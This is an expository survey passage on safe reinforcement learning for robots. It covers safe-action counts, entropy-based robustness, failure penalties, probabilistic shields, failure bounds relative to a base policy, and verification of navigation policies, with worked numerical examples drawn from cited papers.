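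A policy can also keep to a small region and perform badly outside it. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) tested this with 160 policies for four simulated walking and hopping robots. The researchers let one trained policy control the robot for a while and then handed control to another. They used only the first policy's best runs and switched early enough to leave at least 500 steps, so recovery was clearly possible. They counted the second policy as failing if the robot fell.

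| Robot and training algorithm | Falls in ordinary runs | Falls after taking over from another policy trained the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Ant (four legs), PPO | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| Ant (four legs), SAC | 0.6% | 2.7% |

Lan and colleagues found that each humanoid policy held the robot's upper body in its own fixed posture, and that the states visited by different policies hardly overlapped. When one policy took over from another, it had to change the robot's posture without losing balance, which it had not been trained to do. The four-legged robot is much harder to tip over, so the switch mattered less. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had proposed testing policies separately on states they normally visit, states they can reach but normally do not visit, and states they cannot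 reach.

Lan and colleagues improved recovery by sometimes restarting training runs from states that the policy had visited earlier in its training. In most settings, this cut the failure rate of SAC policies after a switch to less than a third, without worsening performance in ordinary tests. They did not measure SafeZones, but a policy can practise recovering from unusual states in training without visiting them in normal use.

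When a robot arm alerts an operator that it has left its SafeZone, the alert helps only if the arm can stay safe until the operator responds. That depends on the states just outside the zone. With a small SafeZone, engineers can concentrate their tests there, but they still need to start some tests outside it.

This way of choosing policies has had little testing. Cohen and colleagues compared two hand-written policies on one grid. Their method counts individual states, so using it on a robot with continuous positions and speeds would first require grouping the states into cells. They leave open how to find a policy with both a small zone and a near-optimal return, and no later work appears to have solved this.

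## Giving up reward to keep more safe actions open

A policy that rarely leaves a small region may still be one wrong action away from failure everywhere in that region. Engineers therefore also consider the safety margin, or how far a policy stays from failure. For a robot that must avoid obstacles, for example, they can measure it in metres. A line of research that began with legged robots measures it by the number of actions that are still safe. Its latest criterion ranks policies higher if they keep more of these actions open, even when that means giving up some reward.

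### Counting safe actions

An action is safe in a given state if it leads to a state in the maximum feasible region, from which some policy can still avoid failure forever. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) counted safe pairs of states and actions to compare two designs for a robot's leg, one a straight spring and the other with a springy knee. In their simulation, a body hops on one leg, and the controller picks the leg's landing angle at the top of each hop. The robot fails if its body hits the ground or it reverses direction.

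The straight leg and the leg with a knee can keep running from exactly the same states, so comparing their maximum feasible regions does not distinguish them. But the leg with a knee has 36% more safe state-action pairs. With a suitable policy, it can tolerate landing-angle errors of up to 20° at every hop, compared with 10.75° for the straight leg.

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr et al., 2019) turns this idea into a measure for single states. The measure, Λ(x), is the number of safe actions in state x, or the size of the safe range if actions are continuous. The paper's example is a spaceship that hovers at one of several heights, numbered downward from 1. In state 5 it has crashed. At each step it can fall or use one of two levels of thrust, and gravity is stronger near the ground. In state 4 the ship is still in the air, but no action can prevent a crash. In state 3, the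 only safe action is the one that holds the ship at its current height, so Λ(3) = 1. State 3 is in the maximum feasible region, just like states 1 and 2, but a single wrong action there makes a crash unavoidable.

The same count works for the braking car. Suppose it has five brake settings, from 0 to 5 m/s² in steps of 1.25, and must hold each setting for a second. At 10 m/s, all five settings are safe at 20 metres from the wall, three at 15 metres, and only full braking at 10 metres.

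A policy can leave little distance to spare and still keep many actions safe. Policy D always stops the car exactly at the wall, but when the car starts 10 metres away at 4 m/s, at least four of the five settings are safe at every second of the approach.

### Why the number of safe actions is not enough

Heim and colleagues define a safe level set as the states with more than λ safe actions. They state that a system in this set can always choose an action that keeps it there. That does not follow from their definition, because every safe action may lead to a state with λ or fewer safe actions.

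Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, show that the same problem affects attempts to rank policies by adding up the safety measure along their paths. A simplified, invented version of their counterexample has a robot with four actions and a choice of two rooms:

- In room A, all four actions are safe and keep the robot in the room.
- In room B, all four actions are safe, but only one keeps the robot in the room. The other three take it onto a ledge, where one action keeps it in place and three are fatal.

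One policy enters room A and stays there. Another enters room B and always picks the action that keeps it there. Both spend all their time in states with four safe actions, so their safety measures have the same sum. But two wrong actions can destroy the robot in room B, while in room A it can't be destroyed however many wrong actions it takes.

### Ranking policies by entropy

Massiani and colleagues solve this by measuring how widely a policy spreads its own choices among the safe actions. If a policy picks action a with probability p(a), its entropy in that state is

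H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a).

Entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same action and highest, at ln n, if it picks evenly among n actions. A safe policy never picks an unsafe action, so its entropy in state x is at most ln Λ(x). This limit is about 1.39 with four safe actions, about 1.10 with three, and zero with one. A safe policy can therefore have high entropy only in states with many safe actions.

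The criterion uses the discounted sum of entropy over a whole run, averaged over the policy's random choices:

S(x, π) = E[Σ γᵗ H(π(·|xₜ))], starting from x₀ = x.

The robustness comparison applies only to policies that are safe from every state in the maximum feasible region. Policy π₂ is at least as robust as π₁ if S(x, π₂) ≥ S(x, π₁) for every state x in that region.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a safe policy can bring this sum to 13.9 in room A by always choosing each of the four actions with equal probability. In room B, the highest possible sum is 2.6. A policy that randomizes its actions there soon ends up on the ledge, where its entropy is zero, and a policy that avoids the ledge must keep picking the same action.

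### Temperature as an exchange rate

Taken alone, the criterion would favour a policy that acts as randomly as safety allows and ignores its task. Massiani and colleagues therefore look for the safe policy that maximizes

G(x, π) + α S(x, π),

where G is the expected return and α, called the temperature, is the amount of reward that one unit of entropy is worth. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the training algorithm used in several experiments above, already maximizes return plus weighted entropy. Its users mostly value the entropy because it makes the algorithm try more actions during training. Massiani and colleagues are interested in its effect on the finished policy.

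The first test used a small grid with a cliff in the middle of the bottom row. The robot starts in the bottom left corner and loses 1 reward for each step until it reaches the right-hand column. A fence removes the actions that would lead over the edge, so the robot has three actions next to the cliff and four elsewhere. The maximum entropy is therefore about 0.29 lower next to the cliff. At a temperature of 1, avoiding one step beside the cliff is worth at most 0.29 in reward, less than the 1 lost by taking an extra step. At a temperature of 4, it is worth up to 1.15, which is more than that loss.

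As the temperature rose, the robot's most likely path moved further from the cliff and took longer. When Massiani and colleagues removed the reward and maximized entropy alone, a robot starting on the left headed for the top left corner and stayed on that side. It didn't cross to the right-hand column, where it could have used all four actions forever, because the way there led past the cliff.

They also prove that robustness in the sense of the criterion never falls as the temperature rises. Let π₁ be the best policy at temperature α and π₂ the best at a higher temperature β, with returns G₁ and G₂ and entropy sums S₁ and S₂. Since each is the best at its own temperature,

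G₁ + αS₁ ≥ G₂ + αS₂ and G₂ + βS₂ ≥ G₁ + βS₁.

Adding these inequalities gives (β − α)(S₂ − S₁) ≥ 0, so S₂ is at least as large as S₁. The argument holds for every starting state, as the criterion requires. The same inequalities imply that the return lost, G₁ − G₂, is between α and β times the entropy gained, S₂ − S₁. At very high temperatures, the best policy approaches the one with the most entropy, whatever the reward.

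### Replacing the fence with a penalty

Designers usually cannot build such a fence because they do not know in advance which actions are safe. A common substitute is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the system fails. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that, for policies trained without entropy, any penalty above a finite threshold makes the policies with the highest penalized return exactly the best safe policies. The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that every doomed state leads to failure within a fixed time.

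Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a simple formula for a sufficient penalty. Suppose a failed system stays failed and pays C at every step from then on. Rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and doomed states lead to failure within H steps. After an unsafe action, the system can earn at most r_max per step for H steps before it starts to pay C. After a safe action, it can earn at least r_min per step forever. The safe action is always worth more if

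C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

If a car moving at up to 10 m/s can no longer stop before the wall, it hits the wall within 2 seconds even while braking, or within 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a penalty above 0.22 per step is enough with a discount factor of 0.99. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives a threshold of 7.2, because the future crash counts for much less when the car chooses its action. The required penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure.

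The penalty needed also depends on the reward. *Safe Value Functions* includes a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When the satellite earned a reward only for resting at its target height, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned the reward anywhere near that height, regardless of its speed, the penalty had to be at least 111, because the satellite could collect rewards in states from which failure was unavoidable.

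A fixed penalty is less suitable if the designer accepts some risk. In another example from the same paper, a system can stay safe or take a rewarding action that leads to failure, and the risk limit allows the rewarding action with a probability of 10%. The best policy always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability gives the same score, so the penalty doesn't steer training toward 10%.

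With entropy added to the objective, a penalty can no longer make the policy completely safe. The best policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the action's value, including future entropy and penalties, and α is the temperature. This probability is never zero, even for unsafe actions. If a robot has one safe action and one unsafe action worth 5 less, it picks the unsafe one 0.7% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 27% of the time at a temperature of 5. If the choice comes up at every step, even a 0.7% chance makes failure almost certain within 1,000 steps.

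Massiani and colleagues (2025) prove that a large enough finite penalty makes the probability of each unsafe action as small as desired. They also prove that, above some finite penalty, the most likely action is safe in every state of the maximum feasible region. A designer can therefore train a stochastic policy and then deploy a version that always takes the most likely action.

The penalty has to increase with the temperature. When Massiani and colleagues replaced the fence on the grid with a penalty, the entropy term outweighed any fixed penalty at a high enough temperature. In this version, a robot that had fallen off the cliff stayed there but could still choose among four actions, so it kept collecting the maximum entropy.

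### Pendulum and Hopper under noise

Massiani and colleagues then tested whether policies trained at higher temperatures are more robust to errors in their actions. They used SAC on two simulated robots, with ten temperatures and 25 training runs at each. They trained the policies without noise, then tested them by taking the most likely action at every step and adding a random error to it.

The first robot is a pendulum that starts upright and fails if it leans 90° or more. The reward is highest at a lean of 40°, but the motor is too weak to keep the pendulum from falling at that angle, so a safe policy has to keep the lean smaller. As the temperature rose, the pendulum settled closer to upright, where the motor has the most room to correct errors, and the policy's return fell.

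The second robot, Hopper, has one leg and earns reward for moving forward and for staying upright. It fails if it leaves a set of healthy postures. The penalty for failing was 90 for the pendulum, but the paper gives two values for Hopper, 500 in the text and 300 in its list of settings.

The table shows the share of episodes without a failure, averaged over the 25 training runs. The control signal ranges from −2 to 2 for the pendulum and from −1 to 1 for each of Hopper's joints, so the largest errors in the table can cancel the strongest possible action.

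| Temperature | Pendulum, error up to 1 | Pendulum, error up to 2 | Hopper, no error | Hopper, error up to 0.5 | Hopper, error up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 8% | 100% | 30% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 66% | 96% | 95% | 34% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

In the pendulum experiments, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.3 prevented nearly all failures with errors of up to 1. However, a temperature of 1.0 did slightly worse than 0.9. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the entropy of exact optimal policies, while the table shows how often trained networks fail.

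The Hopper results are harder to interpret because success rates varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at a temperature of 1.0 and errors of up to 0.5. At high temperatures, some runs produced a slow hop, while others produced a robot that stood still and collected only the reward for staying upright. Massiani and colleagues call standing still "arguably the most robust behaviour", but it is useless if the robot is supposed to travel.

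The Hopper figures combine policies that hop with policies that stand still, so part of the improvement may come from robots that had stopped hopping. Thomas and colleagues removed the reward for staying upright from their Hopper experiments because it indirectly rewards safety. Without that reward, standing still would earn nothing, but at a high enough temperature a robot might do it anyway to increase entropy. A more reliable remedy is to set a minimum return and compare margins only among policies that reach it.

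Neither experiment compares entropy with a simpler way to keep a safety margin. For the pendulum, a designer could train without entropy but penalize any lean beyond, say, 60°. If that gave the same resistance to errors for the same loss of return, there would be little reason to use entropy on a system whose dangerous direction is already known. Entropy would be more useful on a robot like Hopper, where it is hard to specify which postures leave the most room for correction.

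### Policies that the criterion cannot rank

The criterion ranks one policy above another only if it has at least as much entropy from every state. If two safe policies have entropy sums of 5 and 4 from one state, but 2 and 3 from another, the criterion ranks neither above the other. The theorem guarantees an order for policies that are optimal at different temperatures, but policies from different algorithms may not be comparable. A designer could average the sums over a set of starting states, but the result would depend on the states chosen, as it does for coverage.

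A more serious problem is that a policy with a single fixed action in each state has zero entropy everywhere. The criterion therefore counts policies A and D for the braking car as equally robust, although A usually stops well short of the wall and D right at it. It also counts all the policies in the noise tests as equally robust, because they always took their most likely action, although some resisted errors far better than others. The criterion ranks the random policies from training, and the designer has to assume that the fixed versions keep the same order.

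The result also depends on how the designer lists the actions. In the right-hand column of the cliff grid, all four actions leave the robot where it is, but they count as four open options. Giving the braking car a second button for full braking would raise the entropy limit in every state without making the car any safer.

### Does entropy protect against errors?

Massiani and colleagues argue that a policy with more entropy resists more noise because the most likely path leads away from states with many unsafe actions, so a random error is less likely to be fatal. They do not prove this link between entropy and noise resistance, and they leave a precise version of the argument to future work.

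Other experiments show that the effect can reverse. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) trained policies to control two chaotic systems, with five entropy weights and ten training runs for each. They then added noise to the policies' observations and measured how much performance worsened. Policies trained with higher entropy weights were more resistant to noise in one system, but in the other, resistance improved up to a certain weight and then declined. Unlike in the pendulum and Hopper tests, the noise affected observations instead of actions, and the entropy weight fell to zero during the first quarter of training.

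In *Viability of Future Actions*, "robust" means staying safe when actions go wrong, while in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) it means keeping a high return when the reward or the dynamics change. The 2021 paper finds that a higher temperature can make a policy less robust to changes in the reward.

Maximizing entropy can even lead a policy to fail. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which actions are numbers from −1 to 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, where a second action between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1 and any other gives −20. A positive first action leads to a bad state, where every second action gives −1. The highest return is available from the good state, but only a tenth of the actions there achieve it.

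The entropy of a uniform distribution over a continuous range of actions is the logarithm of the range's width. At a temperature of 1, and ignoring the slight discount, the good state is worth about 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.6. The bad state is worth about −1 + ln 2 = −0.3, so training with an entropy bonus favors the bad state. SAC did learn to go there, while PPO, trained without the bonus, went to the good state.

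A designer who expects errors might prefer SAC's choice here, since a slip in the good state reduces the reward by 20. SAC's behavior in two larger simulations by Zhang and colleagues is harder to defend. When a fast vehicle was about to leave its path, SAC steered it further away, while PPO braked and steered it back. A quadrotor trained with SAC did not produce enough thrust to stay on its path. In both cases, only a few precise actions would have helped, and the states further off course had high entropy because all the actions there were about equally poor.

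A large enough failure penalty should prevent this if failure is unavoidable from those states, because it lowers their value however much entropy they offer. It does not help if the states are only bad for the task. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a second value estimate without entropy and relied on it wherever the two estimates differed strongly. This corrected most of SAC's errors in both simulations, but comparing the estimates requires checking values across the whole range of actions in each state, which is unrealistic for robots with many joints.

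## Choosing when safety is only a probability

When no policy can rule out failure, as with the drone that a gust may blow into a wall, rules based on the maximum feasible region cannot rank policies. A designer can instead set a limit on the probability of failure and choose among the policies that meet it. The limit can apply to each step or to a whole run, and these two kinds of limit can lead to very different choices.

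### Risk per step and risk per run

Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of failure at every step, independently of the other steps. Its chance of completing 100 steps without failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, so it fails in about 63% of runs. To reduce the risk for the whole run to 1%, the risk per step would have to be about 0.01%.

If the steps are not independent, the rate per step is even less informative. Robots X and Y from the first section both spend an average of one step in 100 in the forbidden zone. If X enters it at a random moment in each run, both robots have a 1% chance of being there at any given step, but X fails in every run while Y fails in only 1% of them.

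*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) limits the chance of any failure in a run to δ. It guarantees this by requiring the failure probability, averaged over the run's n steps, to be at most δ/n. For a 5% limit over 100 steps, the average must be at most 0.05%.

This condition works whether or not the steps are independent, because it limits the expected number of failed steps to δ. It is the cautious substitute from the first section and would reject Y. It may also be impossible to satisfy. The proof that a suitable policy exists assumes that some policy keeps the risk for the whole run to δ/n, so a designer who wants a 5% risk limit over 100 steps relies on 0.05% being achievable.

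### Why no shield can allow every safe policy

A shield checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces those it does not allow. It has to work with any policy, including one that is still learning. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) say that a shield allows a policy if it never changes that policy's choices. One shield is more permissive than another if it allows all the same policies and at least one more. A more permissive shield therefore lets a designer choose from more policies that can be used unchanged.

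If the acceptable probability of failure is zero, a classical shield can be both safe and as permissive as possible. It blocks every action that creates a risk of failure and never interferes with a policy that has no risk. If some risk is acceptable, this shield is too strict because it blocks any action that raises the failure probability even slightly above its minimum. A δ-shield allows a limited increase at each step, but small increases can add up to a large one.

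Heck and colleagues illustrate this with a system that passes through three stages. In each of the first two, the policy can take a risky action, which causes failure with probability 10%, or a cautious one, which adds no risk. The last stage always carries a 10% risk of failure. Suppose the failure probability must not exceed 20%. A policy that takes one risky action fails with probability 19%, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes two fails with probability 27.1%. At both stages, the risky action raises the remaining risk from 10% to 19%, so a shield that checks each stage separately must allow it both times or neither time.

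A shield that remembers earlier actions can avoid this mistake, but memory does not solve a deeper problem. In another example from the paper, the system moves to a left or a right state, each with probability 50%. In either state, the policy can take a harmless action or one that certainly leads to failure. The limit on the probability of failure is 50%.

Policy L takes the fatal action only on the left, and policy R takes it only on the right. Both fail in half of all runs, so both are safe under the limit. To allow both policies, the shield must permit the fatal action on both sides. But then it also permits a third policy that takes the fatal action on both sides and fails in every run. The shield cannot distinguish this policy from L in a run that goes left, because the two differ only on the right. It can therefore allow L or R, but not both.

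Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state system in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and allow every safe policy. This is because the branches share one allowance of risk, but each run reveals the policy's choices on only one branch. When the limit is zero, there is no allowance to share, so the conflict disappears.

The result concerns shields that must handle unknown policies. A designer with a short list of finished policies and an accurate model can calculate each policy's failure probability over all branches. The designer would then approve both L and R and reject the third policy.

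### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since no shield can have both properties in general, Heck and colleagues propose several that give up part of one. The optimistic shield works as if the policy took the safest actions on every path except the current one. It adds up how much each choice on the current path has raised the failure probability above its minimum, weighting each increase by the probability of reaching that choice. It allows further choices until the total exceeds the spare risk, which is the limit minus the minimum. This shield allows every safe policy but also some unsafe ones.

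The pessimistic shield works as if the policy took the most dangerous actions on every other path. It adds up how much risk the policy has avoided so far, compared with the most dangerous policy. It allows only the safest actions until the avoided risk is large enough to keep even the worst case within the limit. This guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but it also blocks some safe policies.

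Applying both definitions to the three-stage system, with its limit of 20%, gives these results:

| First stage | Second stage | Failure probability | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 10% | allows | allows |
| Cautious | Risky | 19% | allows | allows |
| Risky | Cautious | 19% | allows | blocks |
| Coin toss | Risky | 23.05% | allows | blocks |
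| Risky | Risky | 27.1% | blocks | blocks |

The policy with the coin toss shows how the optimistic shield can fail. The spare risk is 10 percentage points. The coin toss uses 4.5 points, and the risky action at the second stage uses at most another 4.5 on whichever path the run has taken. Each path stays under 10 points, but the two paths together use 13.05. The pessimistic shield makes the opposite error in the third row. It blocks the risky action that the policy proposes at the first stage because the policy has not yet avoided any risk, even though the policy would have been cautious later.

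A saturated shield guarantees the limit but would lose that guarantee if it allowed any additional policy. In the example with the left and right states, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only on the left and another only on the right. Others allow it in both states with limited probability, for example up to 30% on the left and up to 70% on the right. The worst policy that this shield allows fails with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 50%. None of these shields is more permissive than the others, because each allows policies that the others block. The designer has to decide where to allow the risk, and a natural choice is where it yields the most reward.

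Saturated shields exist for every system and every limit, but the proof does not give a general way to construct one. Heck and colleagues approach one step by step:

1. Start with the classical shield.
2. Take a choice from a record of the policy's past runs and add it to the allowed choices.
3. Calculate the failure probability of the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow.
4. Keep the new choice if this probability is within the limit, and otherwise remove it. Then return to step 2.

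The order matters because early additions can use up the allowance before more useful choices come up. An online version starts without a record and updates the shield after each run. Updating it during a run would be unsafe. In the left-right example, the shield would add the fatal left action when a run went left and the fatal right action when it went right, so every run would fail.

### What the shields allowed in simulation

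Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone-delivery grids and a power-management problem for a battery-driven device. The largest system had about 87,000 states. In each system, they applied shields with three different limits to a greedy policy that ignored safety, a timid policy trained to prefer safe choices and a policy that acted at random.

The table shows results for the greedy policy with a limit of 20%. Each entry for a shield gives the share of proposed actions it allowed, followed by the failure probability of the shielded policy. The δ-shield here is a version that limits the absolute increase in risk.

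| System | Failures without a shield | Classical | δ-shield | Built from recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% / 0% | 73.5% / 12.5% | 96.8% / 12.5% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% / 0% | 100% / 47.9% | 90.8% / 9.7% |
| Smaller drone grid | 24.0% | 20.7% / 0% | 100% / 24.0% | 65.6% / 20.0% |
| Larger drone grid | 91.2% | 16.0% / 0% | 91.5% / 13.9% | 74.3% / 20.0% |

The shields built from recorded runs kept every policy within the limit and allowed far more actions than the classical shield. The δ-shield broke the limit on two of the four systems. On the larger drone grid, it stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the guaranteed shield, but there was no guarantee that it would stay within the limit. The guaranteed shield can be stricter than necessary. In the corridor, it blocked about 3% of the greedy policy's actions even though that policy was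 already safe.

The gains were smaller with stricter limits. At a limit of 5%, the classical shield allowed the greedy policy 2% of actions in the corridor, and no guaranteed shield allowed more. The pessimistic shield behaved much like the classical one throughout, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the δ-shield. The online version allowed only slightly fewer actions than the one built from recorded runs, so engineers can use it without collecting data first.

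Shields that did not use the history of the run usually allowed fewer actions than shields that used it. For the random policy on the smaller drone grid, however, the shield without memory allowed 81.2% of actions at a limit of 20%, compared with 72.2% for the shield that used the full history. A shield without memory can reuse what it has learned about a state regardless of how the system got there, while a shield with memory has to learn about each history separately.

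The comparison measures permissiveness by the share of allowed actions. This is only a rough guide to reward, because blocking one action may prevent a robot from reaching its goal, while blocking a hundred others may make no difference. All these shields also need the exact probability that each action leads to each state.

### Staying close to a policy with a known failure rate

Engineers who don't have such a model may still have a policy that they have tested thoroughly. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, use this base policy to limit the failure probability of a new task policy before anyone runs it. Let α be the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same action in the same state:

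π_task(a|s) / π_base(a|s) ≤ α for every action a and state s.

If the base policy fails with probability at most ε_base in runs of up to T steps, the task policy fails with probability at most

ε_task = ε_base αᵀ.

The probability of any particular run that ends in failure is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, and each of the T action probabilities is at most α times as large under the task policy. The run is therefore at most αᵀ times as likely under that policy, and adding up all the failing runs gives the bound. The argument doesn't require any knowledge of how the environment works.

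Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. From about 10,000 runs, they calculated with 99.99999% confidence that the base policy's probability of failure was at most 0.9%. Runs lasted at most 21 steps, so with α = 1.12 the bound for the task policy is 0.009 × 1.12²¹, or about 10%. With α = 1.25 the bound is about 98%, which is practically useless.

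The bound depends as much on the length of the run as on the ratio. Over 100 steps, α would have to be about 1.024 to give the same 10% bound, even if the base policy's failure rate stayed at 0.9%. Cloete and colleagues therefore made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and shortened the maximum run from 100 steps to 21.

SPoRt enforces the ratio by replacing the task policy's action probabilities at each step with the closest ones that respect α. Unlike the projection onto recoverable actions in PS2-RL, this requires no simulation of what happens next. It does require a stochastic base policy, because the ratio is infinite for any action that the task policy might take but the base policy never does. A deterministic base policy therefore leaves no room for improvement.

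The task reward encouraged the robot to reach the goal quickly. Cloete and colleagues report performance as the average number of steps in successful runs. The table shows results for task policies trained with the ratio limit. The third column gives an upper bound calculated from 1,000 test runs of each finished policy.

| α | Bound before running the policy | Bound from test runs | Steps to the goal |
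|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.9% | about 2.5% | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | 10% | about 2.5% | 13.7 |
| 100 | none | about 2.5% | 12.0 |

The robot gained very little speed within the range where the guarantee is meaningful. Raising the bound from 0.9% to 10% made it only 2% faster. At α = 100 it was 14% faster, but the formula gives no guarantee there. When Cloete and colleagues instead trained a task policy without regard to safety and applied the limit afterwards, the robot took 11.3 steps at α = 100 but failed much more often.

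The bound is also far above the failure rates in the tests. At α = 1.25 it is about 40 times the bound from test runs, which is higher than the likely failure rate because it allows for sampling error. If the tests used the same confidence level as for the base policy, a bound of 2.5% corresponds to three or four failures in 1,000 runs. The base policy has a bound of 2.5% in one column and 0.9% in the other because the tests used a smaller sample.

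The gap is large partly because the ratio does not depend on which actions are dangerous. Suppose the base policy chooses between a safe and a dangerous action with equal probability. A task policy that picks the safe action 60% of the time has α = 1.2, and so does one that picks the dangerous action 60% of the time. The formula raises the failure bound by the same factor for both, although the first policy is safer than the base policy. SPoRt's bound can therefore justify trying a policy that differs slightly from a trusted one, but it is a poor way to rank two new policies.

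### How the accepted risk changes the ranking

The limit on failure also determines which states count as safe. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) defines the safe set S(π, ε) of a policy π as the states from which it fails with probability less than ε. The maximal safe set S*(ε) contains every state from which some policy can keep the failure probability below ε. This set is a counterpart to the maximum feasible region for systems in which some risk is unavoidable. Suppose the drone faces a one-in-a-million risk of failure from gusts at each of 1,000 steps and no other danger. Its total risk is about 0.1%, so every position is in S*(1%).

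Raising ε, the accepted probability of failure, can only enlarge a policy's safe set, but it may enlarge one policy's set more than another's. Suppose policy M fails with probability 2% from each of ten starting positions, while policy N fails with probability 0.5% from six of them and 20% from the other four. At ε = 1%, N's safe set covers six positions and M's covers none. At ε = 5%, M's covers all ten and N's still covers six. At ε = 25%, both cover all ten, so a designer could choose between the policies by reward. In a random system, coverage is therefore defined only for a chosen level of risk.

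RECREG uses these sets to decide when a task policy may act. It trains a backup policy to minimize the failure probability. At step t, the shield calculates the risk of taking the proposed action once and then following the backup policy. If this risk is below a step limit εₜ, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup policy acts. The task policy learns to get the highest return from the actions that pass. A higher limit lets more actions pass, so the best achievable return can rise but not fall.

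According to the paper's safety theorem, a run fails with probability at most ε if the backup policy's risk from the start is below ε and the step limits add up to no more than ε. The theorem seems to need a stricter condition, because its proof leaves out the risk of the steps that the backup policy takes before the task policy acts. Suppose a robot faces an unavoidable 4% risk at its first step, and the backup policy is perfectly safe after that. With ε = 5% and 100 steps, each step limit is 0.05%. The shield could then allow 99 task actions that each carry a risk just under 0.05%, for a total failure probability of about 8.6%. The guarantee holds if the backup policy's risk from the start plus all the step limits is no more than ε.

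How a designer divides the allowed risk among steps also affects the choice of policy. Equal shares are simple but usually too cautious, since a robot may need one risky action and then none. For tasks with no fixed end, equal shares would add up to more than any limit, so the shares must shrink over time. One series in the paper gives 61% of the allowance to the first step and about 0.006% to the hundredth, which favours policies that take their risks early. A more flexible method keeps a running balance of the remaining allowance and subtracts only the immediate risk of each action.

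Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with ProbShield, an earlier method that divides the allowance among the possible next states. Both used exact models of four small environments, and RECREG had the higher return in all four. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety probability once, by no more than the reported error.

In a media-streaming task, the limit on failure was 4%. RECREG's policies failed in 4.9% of runs and had an average return of −21.4, while ProbShield's failed in 1.0% and had an average return of −26.0. A designer who could accept a 6% risk would choose RECREG's policies for their higher return. If the limit were 2%, only ProbShield's would qualify. Retraining with either new limit might change the result, since each method adapts its policies to the allowed risk.

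## Choosing among 780 robot navigation policies by formal verification

A policy that rarely fails in test runs may still act unsafely on some untested input. Formal verification can determine whether such an input exists for a neural network. A program called a verifier checks a whole range of inputs at once, and either finds one that leads to an unsafe action or proves that the range contains none. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) used a verifier to choose among 780 policies that had all performed well in training.

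The policies steer a Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled research robot, to a target through an arena for which it has no map. Seven lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser beams and have a range of 1 metre, point forward and to the sides at 30° intervals. Each policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. It receives the seven distances and the direction and distance of the target, and scores three actions: move forward 5 centimetres, turn left 30° on the spot, or turn right 30° on the spot. The robot takes the action with the highest score.

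Amir and colleagues used three training algorithms: DDQN, which estimates the value of each action; Reinforce, which adjusts the action probabilities directly; and PPO, which combines the two approaches. For each algorithm, they used 52 random seeds and saved five versions of the policy from each seed at different stages of training. This gave 260 policies per algorithm, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training.

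### How a verifier answers a query

A query consists of a network N and two conditions. P describes the inputs of interest, and Q describes the behaviour that the engineer wants to rule out, which is the negation of the desired behaviour. The verifier looks for an input x that satisfies

P(x) and Q(N(x)).

If it finds one, it reports SAT (satisfiable) and returns x as a counterexample, which shows that the policy violates the property. If it proves that no such x exists, it reports UNSAT (unsatisfiable), which means the property holds for every input that satisfies P.

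A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs because the network has a simple structure. Each hidden neuron calculates a weighted sum and outputs that sum if it is positive or zero otherwise. Once the verifier fixes which neurons output zero, the network is linear, and standard methods can find its highest and lowest scores. However, with 32 hidden neurons, there are up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of neurons that output zero.

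Many verifiers avoid most of these combinations by calculating rough bounds first. In an invented example, a network receives the distance x to an obstacle, between 14 and 18 centimetres, and must not move forward. One hidden neuron outputs x − 16 and another outputs 16 − x, with negative values replaced by zero. The score for moving forward minus the score for turning equals the sum of the two outputs minus 3. Each output is at most 2, so the difference is at most 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which does not rule out moving forward. If the verifier splits the range at 16, one neuron outputs zero in each half, so the difference is at most 2 − 3 = −1 and the network never moves forward.

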